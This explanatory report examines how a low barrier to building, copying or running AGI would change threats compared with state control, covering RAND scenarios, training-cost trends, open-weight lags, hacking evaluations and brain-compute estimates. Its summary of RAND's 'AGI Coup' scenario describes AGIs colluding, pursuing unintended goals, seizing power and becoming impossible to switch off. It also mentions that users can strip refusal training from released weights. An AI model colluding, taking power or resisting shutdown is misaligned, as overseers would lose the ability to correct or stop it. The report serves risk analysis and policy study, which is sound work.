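# How a low barrier to building AGI would change the threat landscape, compared with control by nation states

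## What is meant by a low barrier to building AGI?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly any intellectual task that people can. The barrier to building it consists of what an actor needs to do so, including money, chips, knowledge, skilled people and, where others would object, secrecy. Much strategic writing on AGI assumes that this barrier will stay high, so that only governments, or a few firms they can control, will be able to build it. If the barrier were low, small actors could build AGI too, including start-ups, criminal gangs, terrorist groups and perhaps individuals.

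Definitions of AGI vary. *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2025), a study from the American research organisation RAND, defines it strictly as AI that can perform any intellectual task a human can. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) in Washington, requires human-level performance only on a wide variety of tasks. More actors could plausibly build AGI under a looser definition, because cheaper systems would meet it. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) goes beyond AGI and means AI that is far better than people in nearly every field.

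### Building, copying and running

The first and most expensive stage of training these systems is pre-training, in which a model gradually learns patterns from billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound. These patterns let it handle new material. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the scientific evidence, pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In a second stage, post-training, developers refine the model using less compute and a good deal of human labour.

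Compute is computing power, and researchers measure the amount used in training by counting single arithmetic operations (FLOP). The largest training runs probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, a law firm's summary of the same survey. One chip doing a thousand trillion operations a second would need more than 3,000 years to do that many. A hundred thousand of these chips would need about twelve days if they ran constantly, and longer in practice because they sit idle some of the time.

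Training produces a file of numbers called the model's weights. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on the release of advanced models, describes them as the parameters that define a model's behaviour. Anyone who has the weights can copy, run and alter the model. The weights of an open-weight model are available for anyone to download, while the developer of a closed model keeps them and lets customers send the model requests over the internet. Running a trained model, called inference, takes far less compute per answer than training took in total, but the compute needed grows with every user and every extra copy. It has also grown with newer "reasoning" systems, which write out intermediate steps before they answer.

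"A low barrier to AGI" can therefore mean three different things:

- **Building.** An actor can train an AGI from scratch, which today means paying for the chips, the data and the staff.
- **Copying.** An actor can get hold of an AGI that someone else has trained, because the developer publishes the weights or because a thief or an insider takes them.
- **Running.** An actor has enough chips to use the system on a scale that matters.

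The barriers to building a model, obtaining its weights and running it can fall separately. A gang that steals the weights of a leading model avoids the cost of building it, but with a handful of chips it may be able to run only a few slow copies. A state with the same weights and a large data centre could run thousands. Policies also affect each barrier differently. Limits on chip sales make models harder to build and run but don't prevent weights from leaking, while better security at a company's servers protects its weights but doesn't stop rivals from training their own model.

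Distillation is partly building a model and partly copying one. A developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher", and the student acquires some of the teacher's abilities without the developer needing access to the teacher's weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that some researchers have done this with as few as 1,000 examples. Because distillation needs a teacher, it can spread the abilities of the best models but cannot by itself exceed them. Engineers have also learned to distribute training across computers in different places, and the same report concludes that less well-resourced actors can increasingly develop and deploy powerful systems. That conclusion applies to today's models, among which open-weight models trail closed ones by months. It does not establish how far the trend would carry over to AGI.

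### The nuclear precedent

Nuclear weapons are the usual example of a dangerous technology that has stayed under state control. In 1963 President Kennedy warned that there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by the 1970s. Aliprandini and Goodwin (2024) count at least nine countries that are thought to have nuclear stockpiles today, and no private group is known to have built a bomb.

Secrecy about bomb designs explains rather little of that record, judging by a project whose declassified papers the National Security Archive (2025) has collected. In the spring of 1964 the Livermore laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, asked two new physics PhDs, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, to design a bomb using only unclassified sources. The laboratory called this the Nth Country Experiment, after the unknown next country to acquire nuclear weapons. Robert Selden, also a new PhD, joined in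 1965, and Pipkorn left in 1966. The supervising committee communicated with the physicists only in writing, so that its reactions would not give them hints. The physicists could have finished a simpler uranium gun design much sooner, but they chose plutonium implosion, partly because they found it the more interesting problem.

By the end of 1966, after about three person-years of work, they had designed a device that a machine shop could have built and that an aeroplane or a truck could have carried. The design went through a "hypothetical test" in April 1967. James Frank, the Livermore weapons designer who edited the project's report, told them that the device would have made "a pretty impressive bang", of the same order as the Hiroshima explosion.

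Nobody built the bomb. The imaginary country would have needed plutonium to do so, and an appendix to the report estimates the cost. Producing 50 kilograms would take a 200-megawatt reactor and plants to process uranium and plutonium, typically costing $60 million in the dollars of the time. Fuel and salaries for several hundred people would add about $10 million a year. A few clever physicists could design the bomb, but producing the plutonium would take resources much closer to a government's. The National Security Archive calls access to fissile material, the plutonium or enriched uranium at a bomb's core, the most significant barrier to proliferation.

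Knowledge still mattered. Frank doubted that just any three physicists would have succeeded, because these three ranked in the top quarter of American physics PhDs and had the laboratory's computers for their calculations. He also thought stolen blueprints would convey less than people imagined. The Archive reads this as a point about tacit knowledge, which is skill that people pass on through practice. The physicists saw no way to design a credible hydrogen bomb without testing.

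Advanced chips, in very large numbers, are the obvious candidate for AI's equivalent of plutonium. They are physical, expensive and unevenly spread. According to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), 75% of the computing power in the world's top 500 AI supercomputers is in the United States and 15% is in China, and a few countries control critical inputs to the chip supply chain.

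The comparison with plutonium is weaker than it first looks. Physics sets a minimum amount of plutonium for a bomb, but no comparable minimum is known for the compute needed to build AGI, and Pavel and colleagues allow that an unexpected breakthrough could cut the requirement dramatically. Plutonium used in one bomb is also unavailable for the next, whereas anyone who has the weights from a single training run can copy them for almost nothing. And someone who steals a bomb design still has to find people able to cast the explosives and machine the core, but stolen weights are a finished product that the thief can use without the developer's skill. Chips may limit who can build and run AGI roughly as plutonium limited who could build bombs, but the barrier to copying AGI is the developer's security and its willingness to keep the weights private.

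### Two imagined worlds and the present one

This report compares two hypothetical worlds: a state-only world, where only governments can build or hold AGI, and a wide-access world, where many small actors can build, copy or run it.

The present doesn't closely resemble either a low barrier or control by nation states. Companies hold the most capable systems, known as frontier models. The United Nations panel found that only a handful of actors have ever trained one, and firms in the United States and China develop almost all the leading general-purpose models. These firms answer to shareholders as well as to the law, and they sell access to the public. The situation could move toward state control if a government took over the firms' work, or toward a low barrier if the firms published their models' weights or lost control of them.

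### RAND's eight scenarios

Pavel and colleagues made the number of AGI builders one of the two axes of their study, which RAND published in July 2025. They assumed that AGI is possible and will be transformative. They reviewed the literature, drafted scenarios and discussed them in 26 semi-structured interviews with AI researchers and geopolitical thinkers, some of them former policymakers. They chose the eight final scenarios for the size of their consequences and do not claim that any is likely. The interviewees saw an earlier, smaller set, which the team then reworked, so they did not endorse the final eight. The team also warns that most interviewees were AI specialists, whose preoccupations may have shaped the result. A European exercise from the same month, by Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025) in *Advanced AI*, makes fewer assumptions and includes futures in which AI capabilities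 level off.

One axis of the RAND study runs from centralised development, by a single actor or small coalition, to decentralised development by many actors. The other axis is the geopolitical outcome.

| | The United States gains | Its adversaries gain | Both lose power | AGI development halts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Several actors race (decentralised)** | Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads | Cold War 2 | The Wild Frontier | The Corked Bottle |
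| **One actor leads (centralised)** | The New '90s | Authoritarian Advantage | The AGI Coup | Mushroom Cloud Computing |

The Wild Frontier is the RAND team's scenario for a world with wide access to AGI. Export controls fail and new producers learn to make advanced chips. The models also spread, because developers release them openly, thieves steal the weights, or AGI is cheaper and easier to develop than anyone expected. States, corporations, criminals and political radicals all deploy AGI for their own ends. The leading developers try to keep ASI under control while less cautious ones train it anyway, and people give AI systems tasks too complicated for a human to check. Some of these systems malfunction and damage critical infrastructure. Governments exhaust themselves responding to all of this at once and lose power.

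All three barriers have fallen in this scenario, which explains much of its chaos. If only copying became easy, a shortage of chips would still limit what most holders of a stolen AGI could do with it. Pavel and colleagues compare the situation to cyber operations, where many small groups can already do damage, and to American fears of nuclear proliferation after China's first test in 1964. Nuclear weapons spread far less than Americans feared, however, so the second comparison could also suggest that AGI would spread less than feared.

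In The AGI Coup, the barrier stays high and the outcome is arguably worse. A few well-resourced companies dominate development and race each other. They use AI to do AI research, which speeds progress until the systems are clearly superhuman, and companies and armed forces that hold back fall behind. The safeguards are built too hastily to work, and the AGIs seize power, rather than a general or chief executive. They coordinate with one another, pursue goals their makers never intended, and become so essential that people cannot switch them off even after noticing the misbehaviour.

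The scenario depends on four assumptions: that capable AI can acquire goals contrary to human interests, that human oversight and technical fixes both fail, that AGIs can collude effectively, and that together they could overthrow governments. The RAND team concedes that the last assumption is hard to assess and does not try to explain how such a coup would happen. It adds that people might voluntarily hand over authority for efficiency, even if the AGIs never colluded.

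The other six scenarios show that "decentralised" and "low barrier" are different things. Cold War 2 is in the decentralised row, but it assumes that AGI stays as expensive to develop as AI is today, so the United States and China are the only serious contenders. The Corked Bottle, in which an accident frightens governments into a treaty that the two powers then quietly evade, also depends on AGI remaining hard to build. In the coalition of democracies, many firms and laboratories have AGI, but attack gains no lasting advantage over defence, and wide use helps society fend off cyberattacks. The New '90s assumes the opposite, that AI is much better at finding security holes than at fixing them, so the American government takes direct control of development. In Authoritarian Advantage, AGI favours regimes with central control and mass surveillance.

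In the Mushroom Cloud Computing scenario, a high barrier itself creates danger. China, cut off from advanced chips and afraid of falling behind for good, considers drastic action such as a move on Taiwan. Pavel and colleagues say that if no one could hold a rival back in this way, AGI would probably spread widely and this war would probably not happen, though other threats would follow. The team set out to fill every cell of its grid, so the grid cannot show which row is safer. It does show that one can judge little about the danger from the number of builders without also knowing whether AI favours attack and whether anyone can control it.

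### Four threats to compare

A comparison of the two worlds needs a list of what could go wrong. Four threats cover most of the literature's concerns:

- **Deliberate misuse:** someone uses AGI to cause mass harm on purpose, for instance with a biological weapon.
- **Accident or loss of control:** an AI system acts against its developers' intentions, and in the worst case they can neither stop nor correct it. The AGI Coup belongs here.
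- **Conflict between states:** rivalry over AGI, or the use of it, leads to war.
- **Seizure of power:** a person, a faction or a government uses AGI to take control and keep it.

The list closely follows the one in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit. Their fourth item is broader, since it covers any lasting lock-in of harmful values or conditions, and they count careless users under misuse. They rate several possible futures on the four risks. A race by the American government to build and control superintelligence scores low on misuse and high on the other three. Continued development by companies under light regulation, which they expect to include the open release of very capable models, scores high on misuse and loss of control, and medium on war and lock-in. These ratings are the judgements of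 two authors who reject both courses and want an international halt.

In their account, the spread of AI makes a pause harder to agree on, as well as raising the risk of misuse. A model of no direct use to a terrorist can still help with AI research, and each additional actor able to do research at the frontier is another who would have to agree before everyone could pause.

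## Once one developer has AGI, how soon could others have it?

Once one company or government has trained an AGI at great expense, others could wait until training an equivalent system becomes affordable, or they could copy work that somebody else has paid for. Falling prices alone would probably take several years to bring a billion-dollar system within a small group's budget. Copying has been much quicker, since companies now publish open-weight models that match the best closed models of roughly three to ten months earlier. Whether small groups could get AGI that soon depends largely on whether those companies keep publishing.

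### How training gets cheaper

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, set out a simple model of how AI capabilities spread. A developer spends *i* dollars on compute. The price of chips determines how many operations the money buys, *H(i)*, and the quality of the training algorithms, *A*, determines how well the resulting model performs. Performance is therefore

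*p = A(H(i))*

As chips get cheaper and algorithms improve, the same performance costs less each year, so more actors can afford it. Pilz and colleagues call this the access effect. The same budget also buys more performance each year, which they call the performance effect. Both effects help small and large developers, so the large ones stay ahead as long as they spend more and performance has no ceiling.

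The historical rates in the paper together imply that training costs fall about 3.6-fold a year. The computing power AI chips gave per dollar doubled about every two years between 2006 and 2021, and better algorithms halved the compute needed for one image-recognition test every nine months between 2012 and 2022. Actual costs fit this combined rate reasonably well. Training a model to 93% accuracy on that test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. OpenAI's language model GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic said it could match GPT-3 for a tenth of the price.

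Newer models suggest a similar pace. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model with about a sixth of the compute used for GPT-4, according to figures published in May 2026 by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. V3 came out 21 months after GPT-4 and scored higher, so the training compute needed fell nearly threefold a year, before counting cheaper chips. Epoch AI also found that the price of running models at a given level of performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025.

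To see what such rates mean, take a capability that costs $1 billion to train when it first appears:

| Years later | Price falls threefold a year | Price falls tenfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| 1 | $333 million | $100 million |
| 2 | $111 million | $10 million |
| 3 | $37 million | $1 million |
| 4 | $12 million | $100,000 |
| 5 | $4 million | $10,000 |

A start-up with $10 million would wait a little over four years in the slower case and two in the faster one. In general, the wait is *log(C/B) / log(r)* years, where *C* is the original cost, *B* is the follower's budget and *r* is the factor by which the price falls each year. Large differences in money therefore make only modest differences in time. If the price fell threefold a year, a group with a tenth of the start-up's budget would wait only about two years longer than the start-up. At the same rate,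 the start-up would wait about four years longer for an AGI that originally cost $100 billion than for one that cost $1 billion.

Meanwhile, the leader keeps advancing. If it kept spending $1 billion for five years, then at the slower rate its money would buy training that would have cost $243 billion at the start. The leaders are also spending more. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in the whole of 2023. Those figures cover far more than a single training run, but they show roughly how fast the top budgets are growing.

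Pilz and colleagues conclude that the biggest spenders will probably discover dangerous capabilities first and that others will follow as the price falls. In the meantime, the leaders can warn governments and use their better models for defence, for example to find and fix security holes before weaker models can exploit them. Pilz and colleagues doubt that this would work in every field, because in biotechnology attackers may have such an advantage that even a superior model offers little protection.

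A leader's advantage also matters less for some threats than for others. A gang whose AGI is five years out of date might lose any direct contest with a government's system and still have the ability it needs for a particular attack. But a five-year lag could be decisive in a war or an attempt to seize power.

The model has some important gaps, several of which the paper acknowledges. It treats compute as the main determinant of performance, although training a large AI system also takes data and talented engineers. It assumes at first that everyone shares improvements in efficiency, but leaders who keep their best algorithms secret would slow the access effect for everyone else. Useful abilities can appear abruptly even though performance on a narrow measure rises smoothly, so a cost curve cannot show when AGI will arrive. AGI might also change the rates in the model. If it could do AI research,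 its owner would benefit first, and the gap between the owner and other developers could widen before it narrowed.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

Open-weight models give a more direct measure of how fast others catch up. Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and uses it to measure how long the best open-weight models take to match the best models of any kind. In October 2025 it reported an average lag of 3.5 months since January 2023, with a 90% confidence interval from 1.1 to 5.3 months. The gap varied a lot. In the summer of 2024, Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 matched the best closed model for seven weeks, until OpenAI released its first reasoning systems.

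Epoch AI found that open-weight models lagged the world's best model by four months from January to May 2026. For each day, the researchers took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the world's best model was not significantly better. This test is lenient. They resampled the benchmark results many times and treated an open-weight model as equal if it scored higher in at least 5% of the samples. When they required it to have the higher score outright, the lag grew to six months.

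The gap in points also suggests that four months is a low estimate. The gap averaged 8 points, and Epoch AI estimates that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, 8 points takes about seven months.

The true gap may be larger still. Developers can tune their models to public tests, and Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse than closed ones when the questions are private. Comparisons that use only private tests put the lag at roughly 8 to 10 months in 2026, compared with 4 to 6 months on public tests. Some of that difference may be an artefact of the testing, since testers often run open-weight models through outside hosting companies whose versions can perform slightly worse than the originals.

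The other reason is that the leading companies don't release everything they have, and what they do release is often months old. GPT-4 finished training 218 days before its release, according to *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), an analysis from the research firm SemiAnalysis. If a closed model exists for four months before its release and an open-weight model matches it four months after, the leader has had the capability to itself for eight months, or longer if it never releases the model.

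### The gap in hacking ability

An average over many skills may reveal little about the particular skills that make a model dangerous. Hacking is the dangerous skill that outside testers have measured best. In July 2026 the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published results for two leading open-weight models. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the better one, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, four to seven months behind the frontier. In 2025 the institute measured gaps of six to ten months.

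The lower figure comes from 70 short tasks in areas such as cryptography and finding vulnerabilities, on which GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months before it. The higher figure comes mainly from a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far in this attack as a model released almost seven months earlier. AISI treats this result as weaker evidence because it has only a few such networks, and none of them has defenders trying to stop the attack.

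Other testers get similar numbers but disagree on whether hacking lags more or less than general ability. The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged GLM-5.2 to be six months behind overall but only four months behind on hacking. Barry's October 2026 analysis for Epoch AI, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found a longer lag on hacking for Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, than Epoch AI had found for general ability in the spring. Differences of two or three months are probably due as much to the choice of tests as to the models.

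The gap between open-weight and closed models can be much bigger on the hardest tasks than in average scores. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describes a joint American and British test from July 2026 in which Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, had 41 chances to make a target run code of the attacker's choosing and never succeeded. The best closed models, with their safeguards switched off, averaged 20 successes.

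Open-weight models soon improved, however. In September 2026, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, by Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, reported that GLM-5.3 was strong at building complete working exploits on its own, five months after Anthropic had announced the first model able to do so. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but AISI has since found something similar with another model. According to AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Moonshot's next model, whose weights came out in November 2026, matches a closed model from June on three new simulated networks with stronger defences. AISI concludes that the gap between open and closed models has stayed broadly the same while both have become more capable.

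It is less clear whether the gap is shrinking over the long run. Cloutier and colleagues argue that it moves in cycles. A leading company jumps ahead with a new kind of capability, others work out how it was done, and the gap closes until the next jump. They divide the history of language models into three such eras and find that open-weight models took about half as long to catch up in each era as in the one before. Catching up took 8.5 months in the second era. In the third it took 4.8 months measured from the release of Anthropic's Opus 4.5, or six measured from that of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which scored higher on their tests. Three eras are too few to establish a trend, and Epoch AI's average rose slightly between its two studies. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), the latest count, puts Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the frontier and Amazon's open-weight model Ergo 177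 days behind.

### From a data centre to a gaming computer

Downloaded weights are useful only to people who can run them. In August 2025 Epoch AI examined which models fit on one top-end gaming graphics card, which cost under $2,500. It compressed each model's weights to about half a byte per parameter (one of the numbers that make up the weights) and left room for the model's working memory. The card could then hold models with up to about 40 billion parameters. The best models under that limit trailed the frontier by six to seven months on three of the four measures, and by about twelve months on the fourth, which ranks models by users' preferences.

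If AGI followed the same path, it would run on a home computer about a year after it first appeared, but there are good reasons to expect a longer delay. Epoch AI warns that developers are more likely to optimise small models for particular tests. Its calculation also assumes fairly short texts, while reasoning models often write much longer ones. Allowing for 20,000 tokens of output, which Epoch AI says is typical of some reasoning models, would more than double the working memory needed and lower the limit on model size to roughly 25 billion parameters. Most of the measures also rely on exam-style questions or short conversations. An AGI would have to carry out long pieces of work without help, and small models may be much further behind on that.

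A group could use more than one card, though. Moonshot's Kimi K2 models have about a trillion parameters. Compressed in the same way, their weights would fill about 17 of these cards, which would cost around $40,000. That is a lot for a hobbyist, but a criminal gang could easily afford it, and renting is cheaper. AISI estimates that one full attempt at its simulated network attack cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, although V4-Pro did not get as far.

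### How followers copy

Falling prices cannot fully explain lags this short. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's GPT-5 took 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, though it labels that figure speculative. Less than six months later, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 scored nearly as well with about an eleventh of the compute. At the historical rate, costs would take about two years to fall that far. Perhaps the estimate for GPT-5 is wrong, public tests overstate Kimi's ability, or OpenAI used more compute than it needed. But a follower also has cheaper ways to get what the leader has.

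One way for rivals to catch up is to learn the leader's methods. Some appear in research papers, and rivals can infer others from how a released model behaves. Just knowing that an approach works helps, because rivals can skip the failed experiments that came before it. Staff who move between companies also bring practical skill. In the Nth Country Experiment, James Frank thought stolen blueprints would fail to convey this kind of skill. A developer that kept its AGI secret would reveal much less, but its employees could still leave and take their skills to a rival.

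Distillation, which trains one model on another's outputs, can also help others catch up. In January 2025 DeepSeek trained a 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba on the outputs of R1, its own much larger reasoning model. According to Epoch AI, Alibaba's original scored 47% on a test of difficult science questions and the distilled version scored 62%, the same as a closed OpenAI reasoning model released four months earlier. By May 2025 a distilled model with a quarter as many parameters scored 61%.

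DeepSeek owned the teacher model in these cases and could use it freely. Someone who wants to distil a rival's closed model has to send it a large number of requests, and the owner can look for suspicious accounts and close them. A company that sold its AGI to millions of customers would find it hard to catch every attempt, but if it used the AGI only internally, outsiders would have nothing to distil.

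Open release makes copying easiest, and it also makes the next model cheaper to build. Anyone who downloads the weights can skip pre-training, the most expensive stage, and refine the model for a new purpose. For example, Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2 and attributes every improvement to post-training, according to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026). The two announcements were only two months apart. Z.ai is a large company with its own experts, so an amateur would presumably achieve less with the same weights. Nobody can take the weights back once they are released, and AISI points out that users can often undo a model's training to refuse harmful requests.

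Theft could cut the lag to almost nothing. A thief doesn't have to wait for a release, and could take a model that the developer never meant to sell. The files are not especially large. Epoch AI lists GPT-4 at 1.8 trillion parameters, which at half a byte each would come to about a terabyte and fit on a portable drive. How far the technology then spread would depend largely on the thief. A government that stole an AGI would have strong reasons to keep it to itself, which would add one more holder. A criminal who sold copies, or an activist who posted the weights online, could add thousands. Without more thefts or a research team to improve it, a stolen copy would gradually fall behind.

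### What could slow the spread

The lags of a few months are lags between large organisations. The strongest open-weight models in Epoch AI's data come from companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, Meta and OpenAI. Kimi K2.5 was cheap by the standards of the frontier, but its training would still have kept a thousand chips, each doing a thousand trillion operations a second, busy for almost ten weeks at full speed. That leaves out salaries, data and failed experiments. Small actors have near-frontier models because these companies give them away. (Whether a small group could manage without anyone to copy is a separate matter, which the next section takes up.)

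Companies could stop releasing the weights of their most capable models. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that when Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August 2026, it held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen the safeguards, because the model was so good at hacking. Z.ai then released them. A company with an AGI would have stronger commercial and moral reasons to withhold the weights, and its government might forbid their release. If every developer near the frontier withheld its weights, small actors would have to steal an AGI or wait, possibly for years, for training costs to fall. They would need to do neither if even one developer released an AGI's weights.

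More developers will be in a position to make that choice. Epoch AI projects that by 2030 there will be tens to hundreds of models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, about the scale of the largest runs in 2025. Many of these may come from the same few companies, so there will be fewer independent developers than models.

Chips remain a limit even after a release, because running enough copies of an AGI to replace a research institute or an army's analysts would take a data centre.

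A shortage of chips could also delay the open-weight models themselves. Many of the best come from Chinese companies, and China has only a small share of the world's AI computing power. If Moonshot, for instance, had to wait longer for chips to train its next model, so would the small actors who depend on its releases.

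## Could a small group build AGI from scratch?

A small group that could neither download nor steal an AGI would have to build one. Today's methods are too expensive for a small group, so it would need a method that uses far less compute. The human brain gives some reason to think that such a method exists, but nobody has found one.

### Bergal's scenario, six years on

In *AGI in a vulnerable world*, Bergal (2020) described a future in which a very large number of people can build unsafe AGI before anyone can build safe AGI. She had noticed that large organisations made most of the progress in AI, but smaller teams soon reproduced it with far fewer resources. She listed four conditions that would make this future likely and asked readers whether it was worth taking seriously.

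One condition is that organisations are bad at keeping software secret. This has held up well, although most of the spread so far has come from companies publishing their own models rather than from the theft and extortion Bergal worried about. Another is that safe AGI is considerably harder to build than unsafe AGI, which still looks likely. Developers use extra training to teach models to refuse harmful requests, which a careless builder can skip, and nobody has a reliable way to make a very capable system do what its developers intend.

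Bergal also supposed that individuals would quickly gain compute, and that unsafe AGI would be a more straightforward extension of existing techniques than safe AGI. If computing power has kept getting cheaper at the historical rate, a dollar now buys at least eight times as much as it did when she wrote. But extending existing techniques has so far required more spending, and leading developers' budgets have grown much faster than chip prices have fallen.

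The most doubtful condition is that software limits progress more than compute does. In *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation*, Kembery (2024) called the opposite assumption "Big Compute", meaning that powerful AI needs data centres so large and expensive that governments can easily find them. Kembery thought that smaller, hidden and decentralised models would increasingly undermine this assumption. Whether a small group could build AGI depends mostly on which assumption is correct.

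### How much computing does a brain do?

Carlsmith (2020) consulted more than 30 experts for *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, which compares several ways of estimating this. The method he trusted most counts signals between neurons. A brain has roughly 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ connections between neurons (synapses), and each passes on 0.1 to 1 signals a second. If a computer needs 1 to 100 operations to reproduce the effect of each signal, the total is 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second.

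Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ operations a second would be enough to match the human brain, and saw less than a 10% chance that it would take more than 10²¹. A single AI chip can do 10¹⁵ operations a second. He warned that the science is far from settled, that a computer also needs enough memory and fast enough access to it, and that the right software "may be very hard to create".

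Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of brain-like AI, puts the requirement lower. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), he argued that 10¹⁴ FLOP per second is more than enough, because a programmer who understood the brain's method wouldn't have to simulate its neurons. Similarly, a laptop can multiply two numbers vastly faster directly than by simulating every transistor of a pocket calculator. He also estimated that a brain stores at most about 100 billion bits of learned information, or some 12 gigabytes. He gave a 75% chance that one high-end gaming computer of January 2023 could run a human-level AGI at human speed. The median forecast on the prediction site Metaculus was 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, which would take 300 of the chips above.

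These figures are for running an AGI. A small group would also have to train it, and one way to estimate the computing needed is to add up what a brain does while it grows up and learns. At 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, thirty years is about 10²⁴ FLOP. A commenter on *Foom & Doom 1*, a later essay by Byrnes, used a figure of 3 × 10²³ FLOP and estimated that it would cost roughly $200,000, falling to about $30,000 within five years. The largest training runs of 2025 used over 300 times as much computing.

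A small company can already afford a human lifetime's worth of compute, but that clearly isn't enough to train an AGI with current methods. Kimi K2.5 took about twenty times the commenter's figure, and it is not an AGI. Ajeya Cotra, a colleague of Carlsmith's who used his work to forecast AGI, gave the lifetime estimate very little weight. *Brain-inspired AGI and the "lifetime anchor"* recounts that she found it hard to reconcile with the size and training needs of existing neural networks. She also thought engineers were unlikely to come up with designs much more efficient than those natural selection had found.

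Evolution might also have done much of the brain's training in advance. A child would then start with the results of millions of earlier lifetimes, and counting only thirty years of computing would leave out most of the total. Byrnes accepts that evolution tuned the brain to some extent, but thinks a small team could find equivalent settings by trial and error.

### Byrnes's case for a shortcut

*Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025) makes the most developed argument that a small group could build AGI from scratch. Byrnes expects that large language models (LLMs), the systems behind today's chatbots, will never be able to found and run a large company without human help, but a different kind of AI will. His evidence is the cortex, the brain's outer layer, which he regards as a fairly uniform learning algorithm that starts out mostly blank. Its design has to be simple enough to fit in the human genome,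 yet the same design enabled people to invent farming, science and rockets. He infers that researchers have yet to discover a "simple(ish) core of intelligence".

Byrnes guesses that someone who knew the method could train a human-level AGI from scratch on about one gaming graphics card. If so, tens of thousands of actors around the world could train an ASI. He also expects very little warning, because getting from the first impressive results to ASI might take between zero and 30 person-years of research, and at most about two calendar years.

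Byrnes expects this speed because a brain-like system wouldn't learn mainly by imitating people. LLMs gain abilities quickly from human text but, in his view, are then limited by what people already know. He compares a brain-like system to AlphaZero, a program that learned board games from scratch. Getting such a program to the level of a skilled human took a lot of work, but making it much better than any human took very little more.

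The brain proves that an efficient method is possible, but not that it is simple or that anyone will find it soon, and neuroscientists have looked for decades. Another reply to *Foom & Doom 1* pointed out that several newer designs match the Transformer, the standard design for LLMs, without substantially beating it. The commenter took this to mean that the designs share a bottleneck and that most gains come from scale. Someone else answered that the bottleneck could belong to the whole approach, as Byrnes would predict, so this evidence doesn't settle much.

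His prediction that LLMs would remain research aids, like search engines and code libraries, has held up less well. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that, in October, the company's agents completed without help 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, twice the share in March. If LLMs do become AGI, large developers will probably have it first, and any brain-like shortcut would come after AGI had already changed the world.

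### Is the know-how already widespread?

A less radical argument for a low barrier is that most of the knowledge needed to build AGI is already public. Techniques in AI tend to be simple once somebody has found them. For instance, current systems are poor at remembering and learning over long periods, but engineers can already name what a solution would probably include, such as summaries of earlier work, searchable notes and longer training exercises. On this view, competent engineers everywhere lack only the money and motivation to build AGI, and the cost falls every year.

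This would leave a small group roughly where the Livermore physicists were, with a bomb design but no plutonium. The group may not even have a working AGI design, because somebody has to find out which combination of ingredients works, and every test uses compute. Suppose one full-sized attempt costs $200,000, the price of the compute in the lifetime estimate. A group that needed fifty attempts would spend $10 million before paying salaries.

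Byrnes answers that researchers make this kind of progress on toy models, which cost very little. That works only if small experiments show which ideas would succeed at full size.

### Improvements that pay off only at scale

Small experiments with language models seem to miss much of the gain from better algorithms. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) set out to explain an earlier estimate that better algorithms had made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed improvements from small language models one at a time and measured how much more compute each model then needed to do equally well. Together, the improvements they tested reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of ten. Adding published estimates for other improvements still gave a total of less than a factor of 100.

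Most of the missing gain appears only in large runs. Switching from LSTMs, an older design, to Transformers cut the compute needed about eightfold at a modest level of performance and 29-fold at a higher one. Gundlach and Fogelson's team extended the trend to the training runs of 2023 and got a 352-fold reduction. For a tiny run of 10¹⁶ FLOP, all the algorithmic progress of the period may have amounted to only about a twentyfold gain, less than the 32-fold gain that ten years of better chips would provide. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) had already suggested that only some innovations depend on compute in this way.

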